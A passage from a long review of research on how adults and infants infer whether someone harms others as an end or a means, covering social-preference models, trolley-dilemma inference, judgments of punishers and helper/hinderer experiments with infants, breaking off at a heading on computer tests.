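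The right-hand side describes someone who is somewhat more selfish and wants the other player to have less. Because both sides are equal, no choice can show which description is true. Choices can distinguish the two motives only if a gap in points matters differently to someone who is ahead than to someone who is behind. Suppose the chooser gets 2 points whatever he does, and the other player gets 5 or 3. A chooser who hates being behind will pick 3, and so will one who wants the other player to have less. If the chooser instead gets 5 points whatever he does, and the other player gets 4 or 1, the chooser who hates being behind has no preference, but the one who wants the other player to have less picks 1.

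Stanley and colleagues therefore looked for a formula with separate terms for these motives. They built 526 candidates by switching 17 features on or off, and fitted each to the choices and predictions of 73 students. The best formula was

U = V_own × (change in own points)^γ₁ + V_other × (change in other's points)^γ₂ − envy × (points behind)^γ₃ − guilt × (points ahead)^γ₃

Here "guilt" only means a dislike of being ahead, however the lead came about. The exponents γ let the effect of a difference grow faster or slower than its size. The researchers compared the formulas using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. A difference of 10 on this score is usually considered decisive. Removing V_other worsened the score by 442, and merging envy and guilt worsened it by 233. Without V_other, the model could represent someone who enjoys hurting others only as extremely competitive.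 An observer of the gate makes the same kind of error by leaving a motive off the list. The best of the established formulas from economics ranked only 255th.

### How many people are spiteful?

The 73 students played online in groups of four to eight. They alternated between choosing and predicting one another's choices, with eight seconds for each response. This let the researchers estimate what each student wanted and what each expected the others to want before seeing them choose.

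| Average weight | Choosers | Predictors' starting beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Other player's points | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dislike of being behind (envy) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dislike of being ahead (guilt) | 0.26 | −0.04 |

A third of the choosers had a negative weight on the other player's points. Stanley and colleagues take this as a sign of spite or sadism, and conclude that malice towards strangers is not rare. They suggest that earlier studies found less of it because their formulas could not represent it.

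That conclusion is too strong. The one third includes everyone whose estimated weight was even slightly below zero. If nobody cared about the other player either way, random error would still put about half the estimates below zero. When the researchers tested their fitting method on simulated players, it also underestimated this weight by about 0.05 on average, which is as much as the average weight.

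Another 11 per cent of choosers had a negative weight on their own points. Stanley and colleagues call this masochism or self-sacrifice, and argue that no strategy could explain it. But the students were playing for course credit, not money, and had eight seconds to read four numbers. Some probably misread the screen or stopped paying attention, which could produce negative weights on their own points or the other player's. The choice of formula also matters, because a second one, which measures each award of points against a midpoint of 3, described 37 of the 73 students better than the first.

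Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. A third of 73 people is not a whole number. The researchers excluded everyone with a negative weight on either player's points and report that the rest valued their own points, on average, nine times as much as the other player's. This average covers 30 people, but the exclusions should have left at least 40. It is also an average of ratios, which a few weights near zero can greatly inflate. The same 30 people gave their own points an average of about three quarters of the combined weight, a ratio of about three to one.

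A negative weight doesn't necessarily lead to harm, because the other terms in the formula also affect the choice. If we leave the exponents aside, a chooser with a weight of −0.1 on the other player's points and average values for everything else would rather the other player had more when he himself is ahead, because his dislike of being ahead outweighs his ill will. He would take points away only when he is behind, which looks more like a dislike of losing than wanting harm as an end. A chooser with average self-interest would need a weight below about −0.17 to give up one point in order to take four from the other player, even ignoring his dislike of unequal payments.

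Players also met repeatedly, could recognise one another and could look up the chance of meeting again, so the games were not truly one-shot. A student might therefore have taken points from someone to get even or to discourage him from taking points. Stanley and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the apparent spite.

The predictors were too optimistic about how much people value a stranger's points, expecting others to value them about a third as much as their own when the choosers' average weights implied about 7 per cent. But they were too pessimistic about how people feel about inequality. They expected others to resent being behind and slightly enjoy being ahead, whereas choosers hardly minded being behind and disliked being ahead. Horita's participants had been far more pessimistic, overestimating the share of harmful dictators more than tenfold. He asked them directly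 about one harmful option, which may have made harm seem more likely than it did to students predicting many kinds of choices.

Predictors' starting beliefs about the weight on others' points also varied more than choosers' actual weights, with a standard deviation of 0.48 compared with 0.27. Students who placed a low weight on others' points themselves were no more likely to expect this of other people.

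People seem to judge how spiteful or kind a stranger is on a fine scale, rather than sorting strangers into a few types. In the experiment with computer-controlled players, Stanley and colleagues compared a model in which observers estimate social weights on a fine scale with more than 15,000 models in which observers choose among a few types. The fine-scale model had an error score of 5,811, compared with about 8,470 for the best of the others and 13,272 for random guessing. A model with only good and evil players did worse than guessing, but the researchers had fixed its prior in advance instead of fitting it to people's predictions. If observers use a fine scale, their prior on harm as an end is a distribution over possible social weights, and they infer how far below zero A's weight lies.

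### Inferring intention from a moral choice

Moral dilemmas show how people judge a harm that comes with a benefit. The model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allows for all three kinds of harm. Harm is a side effect in the ordinary trolley problem and a means in its loop variant. To cover harm as a goal, the model includes a prior probability that the agent simply wants the people on a track dead.

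The researchers apply their counterfactual test by drawing the decision as an influence diagram, a graph that links a choice to its results and the results to what the agent values. A result counts as intended if deleting it from the graph changes the agent's best choice. Sometimes the choice changes only when they delete two results together, as when either saving five friends or killing one enemy would be reason enough for the agent to divert the trolley. Both results then count as intended.

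The observer has to work out what the agent values. In the model, an agent who wishes everyone well values each life equally, but the value he places on each track also varies at random. His chance of saving the people on a track is then proportional to how many there are.

Suppose there is one stranger on the main track and two on the side track, and the agent throws the switch, killing the two. Before this, the observer thought there was a 10 per cent chance, separately for each track, that the agent wanted the people on it dead. (To keep the sums short, we leave out a further possibility in the model, an agent who always wants to kill as many people as he can.)

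A well-meaning agent would throw the switch with probability 1/3, one who wanted only the two dead with probability 1, one who wanted all three dead with probability 2/3, and one who wanted only the one dead with probability 0. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.81 × 1/3 = 0.27, 0.09 × 1 = 0.09, 0.01 × 2/3 = 0.007 and 0. The second and third products make up 0.097 of the 0.367 total, so the probability that the agent wanted the two dead, whether or not he also wanted the one dead, rises from 0.10 to 0.26.

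Who the people are also matters, because the model includes a norm that loved ones count for more. For example, half of all agents might follow this norm and value a brother as much as five strangers.

| Saved | Killed | Probability that the agent wanted the victims dead |
|---|---|---|
| Five strangers | One stranger | 0.12 |
| One stranger | Two strangers | 0.26 |
| The agent's brother | Two strangers | 0.18 |

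Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that participants considered it highly impermissible to kill two strangers to save one, and inferred that the agent meant to kill them. When the one saved was the agent's brother, participants considered the choice permissible and inferred an innocent reason for it, that the agent was putting family first.

Our observer would be more than half sure of ill will in the first case if his prior were about 0.22 instead of 0.10, or if he believed that well-meaning people rarely choose the worse option by mistake. We can't tell from people's judgments about this one case which of these explains their suspicion.

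The researchers then turn the probability of intended harm into a probability that someone will consider the act permissible:

P(permissible) = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (0.3 − P(harm intended))))

A 30 per cent suspicion of intended harm is therefore enough to make the two verdicts equally likely. If we treat wanting the victims dead as intending the harm, the formula gives 57 per cent for the stranger and 70 per cent for the brother. A rival formula that counts only lives gives 43 per cent in both cases, because the outcome is the same. The full model takes a weighted average of the two formulas.

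*Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, Kleiman-Weiner's summary of his thesis, reports that this approach predicts the fine detail of people's judgments about intention and permissibility in classic and new dilemmas. On this account, those judgments come in degrees even when people follow absolute rules, such as never intending harm, because people are often unsure what the agent intended.

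An act that looks harmful may also be the first step of a harmless plan. In one new dilemma, the agent diverts the trolley away from one person and towards five, but a second switch further along can send it down an empty track. An observer who saw only the first switch thrown would have to judge the agent by an unfinished plan. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to accept throwing the first switch if they think the agent means to throw the second.

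Most trolley stories leave out what the agent wants, yet people seem confident that he wants to save the five. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, attribute this to a "good intention prior". When an action has a good effect and a bad one, people presume that the agent intended only the good one, unless they have evidence to the contrary. Levine and colleagues report evidence for this from experiments with adults and preschool children. They suggest that people may be born with the presumption or learn it from simpler actions with only one notable effect.

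This seems to conflict with Knobe's finding that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. But "intentional" can mean either that someone knowingly caused a result or that the result was his goal, and Levine and colleagues address only goals. A person might well say that A starved B intentionally and still think A's goal was to reach his own food. It is less clear whether the presumption would lead people to infer that goal, because A's meal is good only for him. Levine and colleagues leave open whether the presumption applies only to moral goods or to good results in general.

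### Inferring a punisher's motives

Someone who punishes another person clearly intends the harm, but may want justice or may simply want that person to suffer. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, studied how observers decide between these motives when they may also be unsure whether the punished act was wrong. They wrote six stories about imaginary societies. In one, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Because daxing is made up, participants had no opinion of it, and the researchers could give them one, for example by describing it as harmful and rare. They could also describe Paji as someone who cares about justice. Participants gave ratings on seven-point scales before they learned Paji's choice and again after each of the three possible choices.

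The researchers modelled the observer as an inverse planner who assumes that an authority chooses a punishment by its total value. Leaving out scaling constants, this is

U = a_target × U_target + a_justice × U_justice + a_self × U_self

U_target is the target's loss, a negative number. If a_target is also negative, their product is positive and the authority gains from the harm itself. U_justice is highest when the punishment fits the wrong, so an authority who cares only about justice wants no more harm than the act deserves. U_self covers anything the authority personally gains or loses. An act known to be harmless therefore tests the authority's motives in the same way as the gate scene in which B had done nothing wrong.

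In the first study, with 358 participants, punishment made the act seem more wrong, but how much depended on what people already believed. Compared with doing nothing, punishing raised the act's perceived wrongness by about 1.3 points if people knew that the authority cared about justice, 0.7 if they knew that he didn't, and only 0.3 if they had learned that the act was harmless.

People who couldn't learn much about the act learned about the authority instead. If they believed the act was wrong, they rated an authority who punished it 2.2 points higher on concern with justice than one who did nothing. If they believed it was harmless, they rated the punishing authority about 1.5 points lower. They also rated the authority 1.1 points more biased against the target for punishing a harmless act than for punishing a wrong one. An authority who ignored a serious wrong seemed biased in the target's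 favour.

An earlier study, *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023), asked 100 adults to rate how the authority feels on seeing the target get hurt, from very bad to very good. This comes close to asking whether the authority wants harm for its own sake. When the authority severely punished a harmless act, people inferred that it didn't care about the target's suffering, which is a weaker conclusion than that it enjoyed the suffering. They did not infer this lack of care when the severe punishment was for a serious wrong.

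In the second study by Radkani and colleagues, 535 participants read about authorities who were the target's allies, competitors, or neither. Punishment by an ally was better evidence that the act was wrong, because an ally has a reason to be lenient. The difference was clear when people knew nothing else about the authority, but only marginal when they already believed that he was just.

The third study, with 361 participants, varied whether the authority gained or lost by punishing. An authority who accepts a loss to punish a harmless act should seem especially hostile, because justice doesn't require the punishment. The results pointed this way, but the effect was not statistically significant when the researchers used the losses stated in the stories (p = 0.12). It was significant when they used participants' own ratings of the losses, which sometimes contradicted the stories. Punishing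 at a loss also made the authority seem less selfish and more concerned with justice. So when the victim might have deserved the harm, accepting a loss to inflict it could count in a person's favour.

Radkani and colleagues then used the parameters fitted in the first study to predict changes in belief in the other two. The table shows the correlations between these predictions and participants' average changes, alongside those for simple regressions that ignore what people believed beforehand.

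| What people inferred | Inverse planner | Target's loss only | Target's loss and authority's gain or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Concern with justice | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bias for or against the target | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Selfishness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The inverse planner did best throughout, but its advantage was smallest for bias, the motive closest to wanting to harm someone for its own sake. How much the punishment hurt was enough to predict most of the differences in perceived hostility. People also considered unjust punishers more selfish than the inverse planner predicted, so they may not separate injustice from selfishness as cleanly as the formula does.

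### The same punishment, opposite conclusions

Suppose one authority in ten is hostile and punishes harshly nine times in ten, whatever the target has done. The others punish harshly nine times in ten if the act is wrong, but only one time in ten if it is harmless. After seeing a harsh punishment, an observer who is sure that the act was wrong still thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the authority is hostile. An observer who is sure that it was harmless raises that estimate to 50 per cent, and to 90 per cent after a second harsh punishment.

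Radkani and colleagues found a similar division in a fourth study, in which an authority harshly punished four people on four consecutive days for the same act. Beforehand, 57 participants had read that the act was harmful and 56 that it was harmless. By the end, the two groups were still 2 points apart on how wrong the act was. They were now also 1.7 points apart on how much the authority cared about justice, although neither group had been told anything about his motives. A third group of 52 had read that the authority was just, but nothing about the act. They ended up agreeing closely with those told the act was harmful on both questions.

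The participants in all these studies were English-speaking adults in the United States who read fictional stories. Their inferences roughly followed the pattern of inverse planning. The studies can't establish how well people recognise spite in real punishers, because the authorities in the stories had no actual motives to compare with the participants' inferences.

### A realistic prior for harm as an end

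The best guide to a prior for strangers is the share of people who pay to cause harm when they have nothing to gain. In Horita's game, 1.6 per cent of dictators did so, but that was only four cases, so the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 4 per cent. These dictators gave up 10 cents to take 40 from someone else. On the long route in the gate scene, A gives up 2 to make B lose 2, which requires considerably more spite. The first observer's prior of 0.02 for harm as an end is therefore, if anything, too high for a stranger, and the second observer's 0.25 is far too high.

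The third of choosers with negative weights in the study by Stanley and colleagues is better treated as a generous upper limit on how many people feel any ill will at all, and it doesn't justify a prior of one in three. If that many people wanted strangers to have less, many more than 3.4 per cent of Horita's dictators should have chosen the harmful option when it was free. A dislike of being ahead might have held some of them back, but it would also have stopped them from walking the long way round to starve B. Ill will matters mainly when harming someone requires no sacrifice.

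Repeated harm at the gate doesn't show whether the harm is an end or a means, so the observer has to rely on the ratio of the two priors. The money games can't measure this ratio because they are designed to remove any further gain from harming, but the weights estimated by Stanley and colleagues give a rough idea of it. Leaving the exponents aside, an average chooser who is behind would take one point for himself even if the other player lost several. If he is ahead, he would still take it if the other player lost one point, but not two. Most people therefore seem willing to harm a stranger for a large enough gain, while very few will pay to do it when they gain nothing else. If A knows that he will get the field, the prior probability of harm as a means should be much more than four times that of harm as an end.

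These rates come from people with little or no history together. If A and B are old enemies, the prior for harm as an end should be higher, but none of these studies measured how much higher. If B has cheated A, the observer also needs to include punishment among the possible motives, or he will misread A's wish for justice as spite.

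## Experiments with infants

The adults in these experiments answered in words, often from a list that already included helping and hindering. Infants can't do that, so researchers show them one character who helps and another who hinders, then see which one they reach for or look at. If infants under a year old tell the characters apart by their goals, people can probably represent second-order goals before they have language or much experience of others. But a reach only shows which character an infant prefers, and the reasons for that preference may have nothing to do with goals.

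### A climber on a hill

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) started this line of research with *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*. Infants watched a climber, a wooden shape with eyes, try to get up a steep hill and fail. Then either a helper bumped it up the hill or a hinderer bumped it down. The researchers repeated the two events until the infants began to lose interest, then offered them both characters. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

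To test whether infants simply like things that push upwards, the researchers showed other infants the same pushes applied to an inanimate object. These infants had no preference. The researchers also paired each character with a neutral one. Infants chose the helper over the neutral character and the neutral character over the hinderer, so they seemed both to like the helper and to dislike the hinderer.

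The inanimate control doesn't rule out that infants may respond to some visible feature only when the object seems alive. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf and colleagues (2012) proposed that this feature was bouncing. In the original display, the climber bounced when it reached the top with the helper's aid, so infants might have enjoyed the bouncing and reached for the character they associated with it. When Scarf and colleagues made the climber bounce after the hinderer had pushed it down instead, infants preferred the hinderer.

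Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that the direction of the climber's gaze mattered. The googly eyes in the display by Scarf and colleagues did not point the right way, so infants may not have realised that the climber wanted to reach the top. Hamlin compared the effects of gaze and bouncing and found that infants preferred the helper when the climber looked towards its goal, even if it never bounced.

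This answers the bouncing explanation well, but infants can also see the climber's gaze, so they could be following a rule such as "prefer whoever moves the climber the way it is looking". The helper in the hill display also moves in the same direction as the climber, as if imitating it or joining in, while the hinderer moves against it. As long as helping and hindering look different, someone can always propose another visible difference to explain the infants' choices.

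### A lion, two elephants and two doors

Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, avoided this problem by keeping the helpful and unhelpful actions the same and varying what the characters wanted and knew. They tested 90 ten-month-olds, 30 in each of three conditions.

A lion puppet appears behind a wall with two openings. A toy duck sits in front of one opening and a flower in front of the other. The lion looks through both, then goes through one and grasps the toy there, for example the duck. It does this four times, and although the toys swap places each time, it always goes to the duck, so it evidently wants the duck rather than a particular side. Two elephants in different-coloured T-shirts watch from the end of the wall.

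Doors then block both openings, and the lion jumps up and down behind the wall without getting over it. One elephant lifts the door in front of the duck, and the lion goes through and takes the duck. The other elephant lifts the door in front of the flower, and the lion goes through and takes that instead. Each elephant does this three times. An experimenter who doesn't know which elephant did what then holds up both elephants and asks, "Who do you like?"

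In the second condition, the elephants are away while the lion chooses between the toys, so they cannot know which it prefers. In the third, the elephants watch, but only the duck is on the stage at first. The lion takes it four times, which does not show that it prefers the duck to the flower. In all three conditions, the elephants then lift the doors in the same way.

When the lion had shown a preference and the elephants had seen it, 24 of the 30 infants chose the elephant that gave the lion its preferred toy. In each of the other two conditions, 14 of the 30 chose the elephant that gave the lion the toy it had grasped before, close to an even split.

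The puppeteer knew which condition each infant was in and might have cued the infant's choice. To test this, an observer who did not know the condition watched the shows and guessed which elephant the puppeteer wanted the infant to pick. The guesses were unrelated to the infants' choices. Infants also watched each elephant's actions for about 22 seconds in total, so they did not simply reach for the elephant they had watched more.

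### The infant version of the model

Hamlin and colleagues tested a model that is related to the maze model but doesn't assume that one agent knows what the other wants. An elephant has to work out the lion's preference from what it has seen, and the infant has to work out what the elephant could have concluded.

The model leaves out effort and social weights. The lion prefers one toy, which it wants on 80 or 90 per cent of occasions, but the infant doesn't know in advance which toy it is. An elephant may want to help the lion or hinder it, or it may be neutral and pick an outcome at random. Each elephant has its own probabilities of having these three goals, which add up to 1, and the infant starts with no expectation about what they are.

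A simplified version shows why the same action can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that each elephant's goal never changes and that the three possible goals are equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that an elephant who saw the lion choose the duck thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the lion wants the duck again. The elephant then lifts the duck's door once.

| What the elephant could know | Probability that a helper lifts the duck's door | Hinderer | Neutral | Infant's probability that the elephant is a helper |
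|---|---|---|---|---|
| It saw the lion choose the duck over the flower | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| It was away | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| It saw the lion take the only toy there | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

In the top row, the infant divides 0.9 by the total of 1.5 to get 0.6. If the elephant lifts the flower's door instead, the helping and hindering columns swap, and the elephant's probability of being a helper falls to 0.07. In the other two rows, a helper who doesn't know what the lion prefers can only guess, and so can a hinderer. Lifting the door is then equally likely under every goal, so the infant learns nothing about the elephant from it.

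Hamlin and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler accounts. In the first, infants work out what the lion wants but ignore what the elephants know. The infants may assume that everyone knows what they do, or they may not think about the elephants' goals and just like whoever gets the lion what it wants. In the second, infants assume that the lion wants anything it has grasped. In the third, they choose at random.

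The table gives the percentage of infants that each account predicts will choose the elephant that gave the lion the toy it had grasped before. The last two columns give Bayes factors, each of which is the probability of the infants' choices under the full model divided by their probability under one of the alternatives.

| Account | Elephants saw a preference | Elephants were away | Only one toy at first | Bayes factor | Bayes factor under weaker assumptions |
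|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 75 | 50 | 50 | | |
| Ignore what the elephants know | 75 | 75 | 50 | 187 | 5.8 |
| The lion wants whatever it grasped | 80 | 80 | 80 | 246,599 | 33.9 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 254 | 116.6 |
| Infants' choices | 80 | 47 | 47 | | |

### How much the door experiment shows

The full model and its nearest rival made different predictions only when the elephants were away, so the comparison depends on the choices of 30 infants. If each infant has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the first elephant, any particular sequence of 30 choices has a probability of 0.5³⁰. If the chance is 75 per cent, a sequence with 14 such choices has a probability of 0.75¹⁴ × 0.25¹⁶, which is about 220 times smaller. The published figure is 187, presumably because the exact prediction was slightly below 75 per cent.

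Much of that figure is due to the rival account predicting a strong preference. Under the weaker assumptions, an account that predicts a preference allows any rate from 50 to 100 per cent, all equally likely, and the ratio drops to 5.8, which is moderate evidence. If 19 infants had chosen the first elephant instead of 14, the same calculation would have slightly favoured the rival.

The evidence against the rival explanation is also that infants showed no preference, which can have other causes. Infants in this condition had seen less of the elephants, who were missing from the first four events. They may have found it harder to remember which elephant did what, even though they watched the door-lifting for as long as the other infants did. The third condition can't rule this out, because the elephants were present throughout and infants had a different reason to show no preference.

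The results are much stronger evidence against explanations based on simple cues. A rule such as "prefer whoever lifts doors" predicts no preference between the elephants, and a rule such as "prefer whoever lets the lion do what it did before" predicts a preference in all three conditions. Imitation can't explain the choices either, because the elephants don't move in step with the lion.

But the experiment gives little evidence that infants recognise hindering. The lion gets a toy every time, and one elephant gives it the toy it likes less. An adult might call that elephant unhelpful, or think it was following some plan of its own. If we remove the hindering goal from the simplified model, so that elephants can only be helping or neutral, the elephant that lifts the duck's door has a 0.64 probability of being a helper and the other elephant has a 0.17 probability. The model therefore still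 predicts that infants will prefer the first elephant. Hamlin and colleagues accept that infants may have been drawn to the helpful elephant, put off by the unhelpful one, or both.

For the same reason, we can infer almost nothing from the infants' choices about their prior for harm. An infant would reach for the same puppet whether it thought hindering was as common as helping or had never considered hindering.

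Hamlin and colleagues point out that children many years older sometimes have trouble taking intentions into account when they judge whether someone behaved well. This may be because choosing between two puppets is easier for infants than putting a moral judgment into words is for older children. Even so, the older children's difficulty is a reason to want more than one study before concluding that ten-month-olds reason about what one puppet knows of another's wishes. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) cites several later experiments in which infants or toddlers took account of an actor's intentions, knowledge or beliefs, so the door experiment is not the only evidence of its kind. However, much of this work comes from a small group of collaborators.

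### Attempts to repeat the results

All these experiments rely on infants preferring helpers, but other laboratories have often failed to find that preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried to repeat an experiment in which a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside, and one character helps it while another hinders it. In the original experiment, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Two groups of experimenters made separate attempts, one following the published method as closely as possible, and neither reproduced the preference.

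In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment using animated videos, with detailed advice from Hamlin. Of the 32 infants, 16 chose the helper.

In a 2018 meta-analysis, Margoni and Surian pooled the results of many small earlier studies and estimated that 68 per cent of infants choose the character who behaves well. The estimate fell to 64 per cent when they corrected for researchers being more likely to publish positive results than null ones. That is still well above half, which suggests a real preference, but it is far below the 93 per cent of infants who chose the helper in the 2007 experiment.

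The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that run the same experiment together. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) report in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months on the hill display and analysed data from 567 of them. When the climber seemed alive, 49.34 per cent of infants chose the helper, and when it was an inanimate object, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 per cent or from the other.

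These percentages imply that about 300 infants saw the living climber, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A true rate of 64 per cent is therefore very unlikely for this version of the experiment. *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025) rewords one analysis of whether infants had lost interest in the display by the end, but leaves the conclusions unchanged.

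Hamlin was the senior author of the study, so it is hard to attribute the result to a hostile or careless replication. In the commentary *Are babies moral blank slates?*, Reinecke (2025) quotes Michael Frank, the founder of ManyBabies, warning against concluding too quickly that the original finding was wrong. Reinecke points out that the laboratories showed infants a video with digital characters instead of a live puppet show, which may have changed how the infants engaged.

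Woo and colleagues found a clear preference for the helper in 24 eleven-month-olds who watched prerecorded puppet shows at home, so video alone probably isn't the explanation. In the shows, a bear drops a ball near a rabbit and opens its arms as if asking for it back. One rabbit rolls the ball back, and another runs off with it. The infants then saw both rabbits side by side for 30 seconds. They looked at the helper for an average of 10.1 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

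Woo and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from the consortium's. Earlier studies had found larger effects with the ball than with the hill. Looking time is a continuous measure, whereas a reach is a single choice that an infant can make for many reasons. The consortium also collected its data soon after the COVID-19 lockdowns, when infants may have been unusually wary of a strange experimenter holding out puppets.

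The last explanation can't account for the failures of 2015 and 2020. The other two are more plausible, but they also limit what the new result supports. It shows that infants look longer at the rabbit that returns a ball, but not that they prefer helpers whatever form the help takes. The two rabbits also behave in visibly different ways, so the earlier questions about cues apply here too.

*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* (Margoni and Tan, 2026) updates the meta-analysis in response to the consortium's result and includes 181 effect sizes from published and unpublished studies. Woo and colleagues consider the overall preference robust. However, the pooled studies also cover characters who comfort others or share fairly, and infants could respond to those characters without understanding that one agent wants to frustrate another.

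The hill experiment is therefore weak evidence that infants under a year old prefer helpers. The evidence for a preference in other settings is stronger, but a preference of 80 or 90 per cent should no longer be taken as typical.

### Recognising a hinderer without avoiding it

Infants may recognise hindering even when a study finds no preference for the helper. Suppose 80 per cent of infants understand which character is the hinderer, but this influences their reaching so little that only 55 per cent of those infants choose the helper. If the rest choose at random, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 54 per cent, which is within the consortium's margin of error.

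Infants may also recognise hindering and approve of it. Woo and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Hamlin, Mahajan and others in which infants preferred characters who harmed others unlike the infants themselves. Infants could not switch their preference in this way unless they could tell harm from help.

Recording brain activity lets researchers test infants without relying on reaching. When infants watch a character fail to open a box and then meet either a helper or a hinderer, a brain response that researchers associate with social perception is stronger for the hinderer. A response associated with attention doesn't differ between the two, and neither do measures of the infants' motivation to approach or avoid them. The stronger response to the hinderer is consistent with infants attributing a goal to it, but infants who only registered that one interaction went badly might show the same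 response.

Infants' expectations about what will happen next are a better guide to the goals they attribute than whom they like. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so researchers can measure expectations separately from preferences. Hamlin and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Kuhlmeier, Wynn and Bloom, in which one-year-olds expected a character to prefer someone who had helped it to someone who had hindered it. Woo and colleagues list further studies in which infants expected a character who had helped or harmed to keep doing so, in some cases even when the later action looked quite different from the earlier one.

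When B's food moved to another door, a hindering A followed it, while an A who liked the left door stayed where he was. Similarly, an infant who expects a hinderer to switch from one kind of obstruction to another seems to have attributed a goal like the hindering A's. Woo and colleagues distinguish inferences about a relationship from inferences about a character. Infants who expect the hinderer to keep hindering the same character may have inferred only that the two have a bad relationship. If they also expect it to behave badly towards a newcomer, this suggests that they have inferred something about the hinderer itself.

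Neither expectation requires infants to attribute a second-order goal, though. An infant could predict that a nasty character will do something nasty without working out what its victim wants. A test of whether infants attribute a hindering goal would need a display in which the same new action helps one character and hinders another, depending on what each wants.

Researchers have come closer to this with helping. In a puppet show for infants of 8 months and toddlers of 15 months, a bear tries to open one of two boxes to get the toy inside. The toys then swap boxes while two rabbits watch. One rabbit opens the box the bear first tried to open, and the other opens the box that now contains the toy it wanted. The show stops before the bear reacts, so the children can't be swayed by its bouncing or delight.

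The toddlers favoured the rabbit that gave the bear access to the toy, while the infants favoured the one that opened the original box. Other experiments have shown that infants of that age often see opening a box as the goal itself rather than as a step towards getting the toy. Both groups therefore seem to have judged the rabbits by what they thought the bear's goal was, though the infants apparently mistook the bear's means for its end.

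### When a character behaves inconsistently

Woo and colleagues also tested whether infants can judge a character that usually helps but once hinders, or the reverse. An inverse planner can easily judge such a character. If a helper gives the ball back nine times in ten and a hinderer does so one time in ten, each return multiplies the odds that the character is a helper by nine, and each theft divides them by nine. After four returns and one theft, the odds have risen by a factor of 9³ = 729. The order of the acts makes no difference, because the calculation multiplies the factors.

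The infants did much worse. In one experiment, 48 infants saw one rabbit do the same thing four times and the opposite the fifth time, and another rabbit behave consistently. They looked at the more helpful rabbit for 12.0 seconds and at the less helpful one for 9.6, a significant difference. But the more helpful rabbit's share of looking time, 54 per cent, did not differ reliably from half, and only 27 of the 48 infants looked longer at it. The infants also didn't look reliably longer when a rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may not have noticed the change.

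In another experiment, the inconsistent act came first, and the infants showed no preference. They may have given too much weight to their first impressions, as adults often do, or a single inconsistency may have been too much for them to keep track of. In either case, they were not combining the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Woo and colleagues cite a study by Yucel and others in which even four-year-olds did not distinguish inconsistent characters from consistently good or bad ones, though older children did.

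This suggests that the infant model describes what infants can conclude from simple, repeated displays better than it describes how they reason. It doesn't refute the model, which Hamlin and colleagues tested only on elephants that always opened the same toy's door. A person with a few fixed rules and a poor memory could pass the door test but fail this one.

### What the hinderer gains

The character that pushes the climber down the hill gets no visible benefit from doing so. Infants could make the same choice whether they thought the character was spiteful, thought it wanted the hill to itself, or never considered its motive. The model for the door experiment, like the maze model, includes no further motive for hindering.

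The ball display is different because the rabbit that refuses to return the ball leaves with it. That rabbit may want a ball, with the bear's loss only a side effect. Woo and colleagues therefore found their clearest preference in a display where the "hinderer" may have no goal of hindering. Infants could prefer the rabbit that returns the ball because it gives things away, or because the other rabbit takes them.

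Infants seem to be sensitive to intentions in other ways. Hamlin and colleagues cite experiments in which infants reacted differently to people with helpful intentions towards them than to people with harmful ones, even when the outcomes were the same and the actions looked alike. But this doesn't show that infants can tell harm as an end from harm as a means, since both are intended.

A person can also hinder someone out of kindness, as when a mother slaps a child's hand away from the stove. Tompkins and Powell (2025) studied early evaluations of caregivers who help or hinder others in reaching safe and dangerous goals. To take a kind motive into account, an infant would have to consider the reason for the hindering, not just the hindering itself, which none of the hill, box or door displays requires.

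Researchers could adapt the ball display to test whether infants can tell intended harm from harm that is a side effect of a selfish motive. Infants could first watch the rabbit playing happily with a ball, to learn that it likes balls. The bear then drops its own ball while an identical one lies closer to the rabbit. A rabbit that only wants a ball should take the nearer one, and infants who understand this should look longer if it takes the bear's instead.

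Testing whether infants distinguish means from ends would need a further step. Infants could see that the bear leaves the stage whenever it loses its ball, and that the rabbit then gets the bear's comfortable seat. On the last occasion, the bear gets up to leave still holding its ball. Infants who think the rabbit wants the seat should be surprised if it runs after the bear and takes the ball anyway, while those who think it wants the bear to lose the ball should expect this.

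## Tests with computer systems

Researchers have tested whether computer programs can tell from two agents' behaviour if one is helping or hindering the other, much as they tested infants and adults. The agents usually exist only in a simulation, so the researchers know each agent's goal and can check a program's answer against it. But the correct answers can't be more detailed than the list of goals the researchers gave the agents.

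### Friends and foes in PHASE

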